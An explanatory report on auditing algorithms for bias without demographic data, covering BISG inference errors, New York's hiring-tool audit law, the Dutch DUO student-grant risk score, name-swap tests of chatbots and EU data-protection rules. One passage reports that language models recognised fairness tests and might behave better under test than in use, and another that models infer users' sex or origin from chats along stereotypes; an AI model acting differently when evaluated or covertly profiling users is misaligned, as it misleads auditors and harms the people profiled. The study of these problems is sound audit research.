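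| 60,000 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 120,000 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

Larger audiences and stricter cut-offs both help, but a stricter cut-off again leaves fewer people to test, and they are less typical.

In the simulations, the corrected test detected skews that the uncorrected test missed, but its *z*-scores are misleading. The correction uses the same four totals as the uncorrected test, so it can't add evidence. It enlarges the measured difference but, as with the randomly flipped labels at LinkedIn, it also enlarges the random error. The significance test doesn't account for the larger error, because it uses the corrected numbers as if the auditor had counted them directly. In the example, the actual random error is about 2.6 times what the test assumes. If there were no skew, the corrected test would still indicate one about a quarter of the time, instead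 of the intended 5%.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann acknowledge that their method leaves out uncertainty in the error rates, but they don't report how often it raises false alarms. The correction still helps estimate the size of a skew, but the auditor needs more people or better labels to show that one exists. With 60,000 people instead of 30,000, even the uncorrected test would detect the skew in the example.

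### If delivery follows the neighbourhood

The proof that wrong labels always shrink a skew assumes that the algorithm responds to true race, so that mislabelled Black people see the ad as often as correctly labelled ones. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann defend this assumption by pointing out that Meta's delivery decisions rely on detailed data about each user, which probably reflect true race better than BISG does. But the data may also reflect where people live, which BISG uses too.

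Suppose an auditor targets 10,000 people in each of two areas. East is 80% Black and West is 20% Black, and BISG labels everyone in East Black and everyone in West White. The first ad reaches 8% of people in East and 12% in West, regardless of race. The second reaches 10% of people in both areas.

By label, the first ad has 800 Black and 1,200 White viewers, so the Black share is 40%, against 50% for the second ad. By true race, it has 880 Black and 1,120 White viewers, a Black share of 44%. The true skew is 6 points, but the auditor measures 10. The labels overstate the skew, as they overstated the gap in car premiums, because mislabelled people are treated like their neighbours. The correction would increase the error, raising the estimate to almost 17 points, because it assumes that the labels have shrunk the skew.

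Meta's system probably responds to both race and neighbourhood, and the balance may differ from one ad to another. An auditor could test this in North Carolina by running the pair of ads to Black voters only, half of whom BISG labels Black and half White. If both halves see the two ads in the same ratio, the assumption holds for that pair. In a state whose register doesn't record race, the auditor would have to assume that the same result holds there.

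## Hiring tools and student grants: audits without inference

Auditors don't have to infer anyone's race if people report it themselves or a government office already has it on record. New York City requires self-reported data for audits of automated hiring tools. In the Netherlands, the national statistics office supplied the missing information for an audit of how a government agency checked student grants.

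New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens job applicants and candidates for promotion. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit compares men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women.

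The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to use "historical data", meaning data that employers collected while using the tool. The rule doesn't mention inference, but the department's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), prohibits it: "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." Auditors therefore can't use BIFSG, which Colorado's draft would require life insurers to use. As worded, the ban covers only the official audit, so an employer could presumably still infer race for a private test.

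### The impact ratio

The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

The department illustrates it with an invented tool that screens CVs. These are some of the groups in its example.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
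| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Native American | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| Unknown race or sex | 250 | – | – | – |

For Black applicants, the ratio is 43.6% divided by 51.7%, or 0.84. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

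If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 Black and 100 White applicants, 50 of each are above the median, and the 20 highest scorers are all White. The impact ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews the top 20 will interview no Black applicants. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object to the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

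### Applicants who did not answer

The 250 unknown applicants are about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. The auditor has to report their number but leaves them out of every rate. This would do little harm if they resembled the other applicants, but people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to state their race.

Gerchick and colleagues work out how much the missing applicants could matter. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known members, and *x* applicants are unknown, then

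$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\le\;\text{true selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. The upper limit is the rate if the tool selected them all. For Black applicants in the example, the limits are 170/640 and 420/640, or 27% and 66%. Dividing these by the White rate gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27.

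Of course, the 250 are very unlikely to be all Black. If they had the same racial mix as the known applicants, about 38 would be Black, and if the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77. That is still below four-fifths. (Both calculations keep the White rate fixed. Some of the unknown applicants are probably White, and they could move that rate too.)

An auditor can narrow the range without learning anyone's race by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Suppose it selected 100 and rejected 150. The Black selection rate must then be between 170/540 and 270/490, and the ratio between 0.61 and 1.07. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing this count, but the law doesn't require it. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes that every audit disclose nine items, none of which requires demographic data beyond what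 the institution already has.

In real audits, the unknown group is often far larger than 9%. Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in total. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several had far more unknown applicants than known ones. In the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, and 28% could be if the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones. These audits therefore can't rule out discrimination, though the results don't show that the tools discriminate.

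Inference could help with this problem. An auditor could use stated race for everyone who gave it and BIFSG for the rest, much as LinkedIn combines survey answers with BISG. The auditor could also check BIFSG's accuracy on the people who answered. Labelling errors would then affect only part of the file. The city's guidance rules this out. The audit is therefore less complete, but auditors don't guess the race of applicants who chose not to state it.

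### Groups too small to count

An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits frequently left out the ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants for this reason.

In the department's own example, when applicants are broken down by both race and sex, only one impact ratio is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. That ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, who are 17 of the 2,571 applicants. Because the group is so small, an auditor could omit its ratio. The published summary would still have to include the number of applicants in the group, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for leaving them out, so a careful reader could calculate the ratio.

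Figures for very small groups can be unreliable. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But reliability depends on the number of people in a group, and the city sets its limit as a share of all applicants. In a file of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could therefore leave out a group of 1,900.

The 2% limit also lets in groups that are much too small. In another of the department's examples, Pacific Islander men exceed it with only four of the 168 applicants. Three of the four score above the median, and their rate of 75% ties for the highest. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would be 100%, and every other group's impact ratio would fall by a quarter.

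An employer with too little historical data may use other employers' data or "test data". The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found used test data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and others used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such an audit reveals nothing about how the tool treats people. The city forbids auditors to infer a real applicant's race, but its guidance does not rule out the use of invented applicants with random scores.

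### Few audits and little enforcement

Most employers haven't published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers, about 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so two companies could use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit. An employer with a bad result also has an incentive to keep it private, because applicants could use it in a lawsuit.

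This may explain why 96% of the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings can be consistent because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 20 ratios would include at least one that low 56% of the time.

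New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

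The department mostly waits for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Six months earlier, its then commissioner had told the city council that the department had received few complaints, was not expert in AI or discrimination, and had been given no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Because so many test calls never got through, the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

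The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has taken a more aggressive approach to enforcement generally, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). It is unclear how far this approach will extend to hiring tools.

### The Dutch student grants

Dutch students who lived away from their parents could get about €2,000 a year more in grant money, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Some claimed the extra money while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency, DUO, gave students risk scores to catch them. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents got higher scores. DUO classed anyone who scored 60 or more on a scale of 0 to 180 as high risk. Its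 staff then decided whom to investigate, which could include visiting the student's address.

The score did not use students' origins. But in June 2023, journalists reported that DUO accused students from ethnic minorities of fraud noticeably more often than others. DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) reports that lawyers involved in two court cases, in 2021 and 2022, had already raised the concern with DUO. According to Erasmus Magazine, students with a migration background were involved in 98% of the court cases over reclaimed grants, though this figure leaves out disputes that never reached a court. The early evidence relied on surnames and personal assessments, as Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) points out, so it too was a form of inference.

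DUO could not check the claim itself because, in line with EU data protection law, it did not collect data on students' origins. It turned to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which has data on where residents and their parents were born. According to *DUO CUB*, an online repository from the non-profit Algorithm Audit, DUO sent the office records on eight groups of students, including their citizen service numbers. The office could then link each student to a migration background and count the students in each category.

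It returned only totals, such as the number of vocational students aged 19 or 20 who lived 2 to 5 km from their parents and had a non-European background. It rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Neither DUO nor the auditors received any individual student's background.

For the risk score, totals like these are enough to calculate the gap almost exactly. DUO sorted students by four types of education, five age bands and eight distances, and everyone with the same one of the 160 combinations got the same score. An auditor who knows how many students in each combination have a non-European background can therefore count the high-risk students with and without that background, with only small errors from rounding and withheld totals. This is the weighted estimator, which Chen and colleagues showed to be correct when, as here, background makes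 no difference to the score once the inputs are known.

### What the totals showed

Algorithm Audit analysed the totals and found that the score put students with a non-European background at a disadvantage. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) then tested whether a program could have detected the problem without data on students' origins. Their program repeatedly splits students into clusters with similar characteristics to find clusters whose high-risk rates differ. It found three clusters among the 2014 students. The researchers then used the statistics office's totals to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

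| Typical students in the cluster | Number | High risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If background made no further difference within each cluster, these figures would mean that DUO classed about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of other students. The actual gap could be larger or smaller. Students living near their parents had higher scores and were more likely to have a non-European background, which widens the gap within clusters. Older students were also more likely to have such a background but had lower scores, which narrows it.

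The program's success is less impressive than it looks because it sorted students by the same three facts that DUO used to calculate the score. It was almost bound to find that vocational students living near their parents scored highly. It could not show that these students often had a non-European background, which the statistics office had to establish.

According to Erasmus Magazine, the linked data also showed that even among students with low risk scores, DUO's inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often. The score can't easily explain this, so human choices probably added to the gap. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed it. Local Law 144 audits would likewise miss bias in recruiters' choices, since they test only the hiring tool.

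The totals could not show whether the score was good at finding fraud, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the students in the data. The score's effectiveness matters legally because EU law permits a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. DUO would have struggled to show this. It had never evaluated how well the algorithm worked, and it gave some students higher scores without proper justification, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

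The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, had already stopped the algorithm and commissioned an investigation from the accounting firm PwC, which found indirect discrimination, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported. The government apologised in early 2024, before the statistics office's figures came out. In May, Dijkgraaf told parliament that the figures suggested the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Ad Valvas, the magazine of VU Amsterdam. The government also announced €61 million in compensation. More than 350,000 students had received a risk score over the years. A state commission on discrimination has since advised public services to stop using data-driven profiling, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

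### What each approach needs

Self-reports work only if most people answer, which is hard to achieve in a job application because applicants have to trust that the employer won't use their answers against them. Even LinkedIn, which was not hiring anyone, got few answers to its voluntary survey. Linkage avoids this problem because a register includes people who would have declined to answer. But it also takes away their chance to decline, so it depends on a statistics office that the public trusts not to share the records.

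The office must also hold data on the right attribute. Holstege and colleagues count students as having a non-European background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. A student whose grandparents came from Morocco may count as Dutch, even if an inspector who sees the surname treats them differently. In the United States, birthplace would be nearly useless for measuring how a system treats Black Americans, most of whom were born there to American-born parents.

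The U.S. Census Bureau has self-reported race for most of the population, but other agencies generally have no legal way to use it. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (King, Ho and colleagues, 2023) examines how federal agencies responded to President Biden's 2021 order to check their programmes for racial disparities. Agencies broadly supported the idea, but major ones did not collect data on race, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts them from getting it from one another. Adding a question to a form is also slow, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires approval for new data collection. Until 2022, the Department of Agriculture recorded some people's race by "visual observation" when they had not stated it.

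These laws protect people from a government that pools all its data on them. They also lead to more guessing about sensitive attributes, as in the study of IRS audits. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed much of the pressure on agencies to work around these obstacles.

In *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023), the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation explored another approach, in which trusted organisations called data intermediaries would look after people's demographic data and help companies test their systems with it. For example, people could tell an intermediary their ethnicity once. A bank would send the intermediary a list of loan decisions, and the intermediary would match these to its records and return approval rates by group, without showing the bank anyone's ethnicity. Xin and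 colleagues suggest much the same arrangement for insurers.

The proposal did not set up an intermediary. The centre later ran a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded separate projects to reduce bias in particular AI systems. An intermediary would still have to persuade people to register, so it could have the same gaps in its data as a voluntary survey. It would also need companies to take part, and unless a law requires them to submit their decisions, those with the largest disparities can decline.

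## Chatbots: testing with invented users

Auditors can also avoid inferring anyone's race by inventing the people. They submit the same request or application twice, changing only a detail that suggests race or sex, usually the name, and compare the results. The paired advertisements on Meta instead kept the audience fixed and varied the ad. Inventing people suits chatbot audits because chatbot owners rarely know users' race, and anyone with an account can run a test.

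Economists had long tested employers with invented applicants. For an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that CVs with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, with callback rates of roughly 9.7% and 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

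Testers still need to know which names go with which race, and they often use the same tables as auditors who infer race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) took names from three lists, including Tzioumis's mortgage data, and kept the 50 most typical of each combination of race and sex. Unlike BIFSG, testers start with a race and choose a name, so they don't label any real person.

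### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) tested whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently depending on the user's name. Users often include their names when they ask for help with an email, and ChatGPT's memory feature can carry the names into later conversations. The study used common American names associated with men or women and with White, Black, Hispanic or Asian people.

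The researchers wanted to study millions of real requests without reading private conversations, so they had another model, GPT-4o, compare the answers. In one example, ChatGPT answered a request once for "John" and once for "Amanda". GPT-4o saw both answers but not the names, and judged whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. It gave the researchers overall patterns, not the conversations.

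To check these judgments, OpenAI had people rate answers to a set of public chats. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with theirs more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes, but less often on racial and ethnic ones. Nobody rated the private conversations, so the results apply to those only if GPT-4o judges them as well as it judges public chats.

Answer quality did not vary with the user's name. GPT-4o flagged harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some subject areas with older models. The rate was highest for GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models and for story writing among the tasks. Stories for users with female names had female heroes more often, which some users might like, so the rate depends partly on what counts as harmful.

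GPT-4o flagged fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender in ChatGPT's responses. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT produced fewer, because GPT-4o's judgments matched people's less well on race and it may have missed some. OpenAI has since replaced the models it tested, but it made the method part of its standard evaluations.

### Newer tests in hiring and lending

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real job advertisements, they invented four pairs of candidates who differed only in name, and asked the model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. That gave 24,024 pairs per model.

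Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers affect the gap. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, only the White candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black candidate did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train out bias first overcorrected it and then brought it close to zero. However, only one of their models dates from 2023, so they can't show that models of that period generally favoured White candidates.

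An earlier test on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) checked whether the same thing happens with job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. It used five models, mostly newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models gave each invented person a score from 1 to 5 and a yes-or-no decision, and ranked these people in groups of four.

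The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. At the usual 5% level, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, and none of the 36 met it. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the rates for Black and White names differed by about 0.2 percentage points. Scores were slightly higher for Black names, by 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

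A result like this is convincing only if the test could have found a real gap. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to some of the rankings and reliably detected the larger gaps, but not the smallest. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity test when they tested hiring, but not when they tested lending or triage, so the rankings of borrowers are weaker evidence of equal treatment.

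The models also recognised obvious tests. When four applications differed only in the candidates' names, every model ranked them equal, and when asked the purpose of the request, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties aren't proof of a hidden preference. But a model that recognises a test could behave better in it than in ordinary use. To disguise the test, the researchers also varied the candidates' qualifications, while keeping each racial group's applications equally strong overall. The models then mentioned fairness testing only 2% of the time.

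Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by about a tenth of a place, which was at least as large as any effect of race or sex. A tester who always listed the White name first could mistake this for racial preference.

### What else a name signals

*AgentFairBench* (2026), another test of hiring, lending and triage, acknowledges that a name can suggest a person's class as well as their race. Suppose a tool ignores race but scores applicants 5 points lower if their names are common in poor families. One tester uses a list in which 80% of the Black names and 20% of the White names are common in poor families, and measures a racial gap of 3 points. Another uses a list in which the share is 50% for both groups, and measures no gap. If Black applicants actually have such names more often, the tool puts them at a disadvantage, but the first tester would be wrong to conclude that it reacts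 to race.

Names also suggest age. A test that compared women's names from the 1950s with men's names from the 1990s would partly measure how the tool treats older people.

Some names barely signal race. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 requests from users with typically Black names and asked it to state the user's race. It answered "Black" for 8.6% of them with one list of names and 35.6% with another. When the request stated that the user was Black, it answered correctly 99.3% of the time. If a model gave a 10-point penalty to users it classified as Black, and never classified anyone with a White name as Black, the first list would show a gap of 0.9 points and the second 3.6. Wrong BISG labels shrink a gap in the same way, but here the error is the model's rather than the auditor's.

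The three lists produced almost identical patterns of answers. Switching from names to some other sign of race changed the answers much more.

### Dialect, address and past conversations

Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a name, a dialect, a past conversation or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two signals produced significant gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who used a single signal would have reached a different result from the majority of signals about a third of the time.

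The dialect test used requests rewritten in African American English, so that "I have had" became "I done had". One model, OLMo 2, never identified the writers as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. A model can therefore treat people differently because of how they write without identifying their race, and a test that changed only the name would miss this.

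Real conversations contain many such differences at once. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 chats by people who had stated their race, sex and other characteristics. They added the same new question, such as what salary to ask for, to the end of each chat and compared two models' answers. In some subject areas, the answers differed significantly by race or sex on more than half the questions.

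Kearney and colleagues counted the questions that showed a detectable difference, and with thousands of chats even a tiny difference is detectable. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the differences, using the same chats, a second collection and three other models. Where salary advice differed significantly, the largest gap between any two groups was $571. On yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was equivalent to about 2.5 different answers out of 50.

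Individual chats mattered far more, changing the suggested salary by up to $20,000. The best predictor was the topic of the earlier conversation, such as a job search or a holiday. If one group talks about some topics more than another, the two groups will get different advice on average, even from a chatbot that ignores names.

Testers can vary more than the name. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses generated five-turn conversations that differ only in hints such as food and hobbies. But GPT-4o wrote the conversations, so they may reflect its stereotypes of a group more than how the group's members talk.

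Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, varied the address instead. They took real mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023 and showed each one to four small open models twice, once with a mostly minority neighbourhood and once with a similar but mostly White one. The finances were identical within each of the 8,373 pairs. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that auditors should compare the reasons for refusals as well as approval rates, because disparities can be hidden in the reasons.

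None of these tests can show who uses chatbots. Among regular users in Britain, the odds of using one for practical tasks were 86% higher for people with a degree, according to *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). Even if the answers are equally good for everyone, people with degrees may benefit more.

### Guessing who the user is

Removing names and questions about race doesn't necessarily prevent a model from inferring users' sensitive attributes. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age, sex and country. They removed messages in which users described themselves, then asked a language model, Llama 3.3, to guess all three attributes from the remaining messages.

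| | Llama's F1 score | Score from always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Sex | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The errors followed stereotypes. Llama inferred from technical questions that the user was a man, and labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain, partly because they wrote fluent English.

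A single conversation reveals much less. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a newer model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven characteristics from one chat. It did better than always guessing the largest group for only two of them, sex and English proficiency. For ethnicity it did worse, scoring 68% against 73%. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the first 5% of a history was usually enough to identify sex and country, but people had sent roughly a thousand messages each on average, so even 5% is typically several dozen messages. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation has far more to go on than one that starts afresh. (Where names are available, models can use those too, and in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* they identified race more accurately than BISG, at up to 84.7% compared with 68.2%.)

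A model that can guess someone's race or sex may not use the guess when it answers a question, but there is some evidence that models do. In seven of the nine combinations that Tonneau and colleagues studied, answers varied with the race the model guessed when asked, and that guess generally mattered more than the race the researchers had meant to signal. But asking the model for a guess may produce one it would not otherwise have made.

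If a model does act on its guesses, an audit by stated sex will understate how strongly it reacts to them. Suppose a chatbot's advice is 10 points better for users it takes to be men. With Llama's error rates, it would take 89% of men and 46% of women to be men, so the audit would find an average gap between men and women of only 4.3 points. Women it mistook for men would get the better advice, and men it mistook for women would get the worse. These users wouldn't know, because, as *DAIQ* (2025) points out, users can't inspect or correct the model's hidden profile of them.

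### Which questions need real people

The gap between real groups has two parts, and changing the name measures only one of them. Let *f*(*x*, *n*) be the average outcome when a system receives request *x* under name *n*, let *b* be a typically Black name and *w* a typically White one, and let E<sub>B</sub> and E<sub>W</sub> be averages over the requests that Black and White users actually make. If every user's name is typical of their group, the gap is

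$$\mathbb{E}_B[f(x,b)]-\mathbb{E}_W[f(x,w)]=\mathbb{E}_B[f(x,b)-f(x,w)]+\left(\mathbb{E}_B[f(x,w)]-\mathbb{E}_W[f(x,w)]\right).$$

The first term on the right is the system's reaction to the name. A tester can estimate it with invented users, as long as their requests resemble those of real Black users. The term in parentheses comes from differences in the requests, including the users' incomes, addresses, wording and topics. To estimate it, an auditor needs real requests from people whose race is known or inferred.

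The second part can account for the whole gap. Chen and colleagues' imaginary lender looks only at income, so changing an applicant's name would never change its decision, and it would pass every name test despite its 40-point gap.

Name tests are therefore better suited to claims of unequal treatment than to claims of disparate impact. They could help show the kind of violation that the CFPB's amended rule still recognises, but not how many people a system has harmed. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Invented CVs could show whether the software reacts to a name, but counting the Black applicants it screened out would require data on real applicants' race and the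 decisions about them.

A chatbot company could get such data without guessing anyone's race by asking volunteers to donate their conversations and state their race, much as Zaman and Garimella did for age, sex and country. But the volunteers might not be typical users, and the company would still need a way to judge whether the chatbot gave one person worse answers than another when the two had asked different questions.

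## The EU AI Act: when sensitive data may be used to find bias

American law stops a car lender from asking an applicant's race, but does not stop it from inferring race afterwards for an audit. European law also restricts inferring it. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so an auditor who infers sex from first names needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the names.

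One exception is explicit consent, but few people may give it, just as few may answer a voluntary survey. Another covers "substantial public interest", but an organisation can rely on it only if EU or national law authorises the processing. The EU's AI Act now authorises such processing for organisations that want to find and correct bias in their AI systems.

### When a guess counts as sensitive data

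In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in case C-184/20 that data are sensitive if they can reveal sensitive information by comparison or deduction. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the case began when Lithuanian authorities sanctioned someone for not filing a declaration of interests. A conflict-of-interest law required people who received public funds to declare their own interests and those of a spouse or partner, and the declarations appeared online. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a reader could work out a person's sexual orientation from the spouse's name.

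In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU applied this test to a pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. Customers gave their name, a delivery address and the product they wanted. Some might have been buying for a relative, but the court held that the orders were health data even if the medicines were for the customers "only with a certain degree of probability". The prohibition applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company is trying to obtain it.

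A December 2025 ruling, recorded in FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), requires online marketplaces to check users' ads for sensitive data before publishing them. Even a false claim that someone offers sexual services is data about that person's sex life, according to the law-firm site eh.at.

Under these rulings, the prohibition almost certainly covers a BISG-style guess. Suppose a Belgian bank estimates from an applicant's surname and address that there is a 67% chance she is of Moroccan origin. The bank has deduced something about her ethnic origin, so the prohibition applies even though the estimate is uncertain. It would still apply if her family actually came from Tunisia.

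It is less clear how weak a guess can be and still count as sensitive data, because the rulings set no minimum probability. When a person's surname is not on BISG's list, BISG uses the racial makeup of their neighbourhood as its estimate, and a bank could argue that this reveals nothing about that person. A cautious bank would still treat the whole file as sensitive.

Taken literally, the court's test could also cover far more than audits. Surnames often give some clue to ethnic origin, and the company's purpose is irrelevant under the test, so an ordinary customer list might count as sensitive data. The three rulings concerned sexual orientation, health and sex life, and none of them held that such a list is sensitive.

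### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a university place, a bank loan or social benefits. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "provider" develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses one.

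Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10(5) would have let them process special categories of data where strictly necessary for that task. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with Article 4a.

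| Who wants to test | Type of system | Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | High-risk | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer | High-risk | No | Yes |
| Provider or deployer | Any other AI system or model | No | Yes |

Article 4a already applies, but the duty to look for bias in hiring and lending systems starts only on 2 December 2027 and falls on providers. Article 4a allows those added by the amendment to use sensitive data to find bias, but does not require them to test for it.

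Article 4a does not cover outsiders who test a system for bias. The researchers who tested Meta's advertisements, for example, neither provide nor deploy Meta's system, so they could not rely on the article in Europe. They would need another GDPR exception, such as the one for scientific research, which also depends on EU or national law.

### Applying the conditions to a lender

Suppose the Belgian bank (the deployer) bought its credit-scoring program from a software company (the provider). The bank wants to know whether the program refuses applicants of Moroccan origin more often than others, but it has only applicants' names and addresses to infer origin from. Assume for now that Article 4a covers inference.

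The processing must be strictly necessary to find or correct a kind of bias that Article 10 describes. EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in services such as lending, so the bank's purpose qualifies. The bank would have a stronger case if it had some sign of a problem, such as complaints from refused applicants, than if it just wanted to know more about its customers in general.

The bank must show that **no other data would work**, including synthetic or anonymised data. Anonymised totals by postcode often won't work, because they may not even show which group the program refuses more often. But if a national statistics office were willing to link the bank's records to data on people's origins and return only totals, as in the Dutch audit of student grants, the bank could hardly claim that it had to guess those origins.

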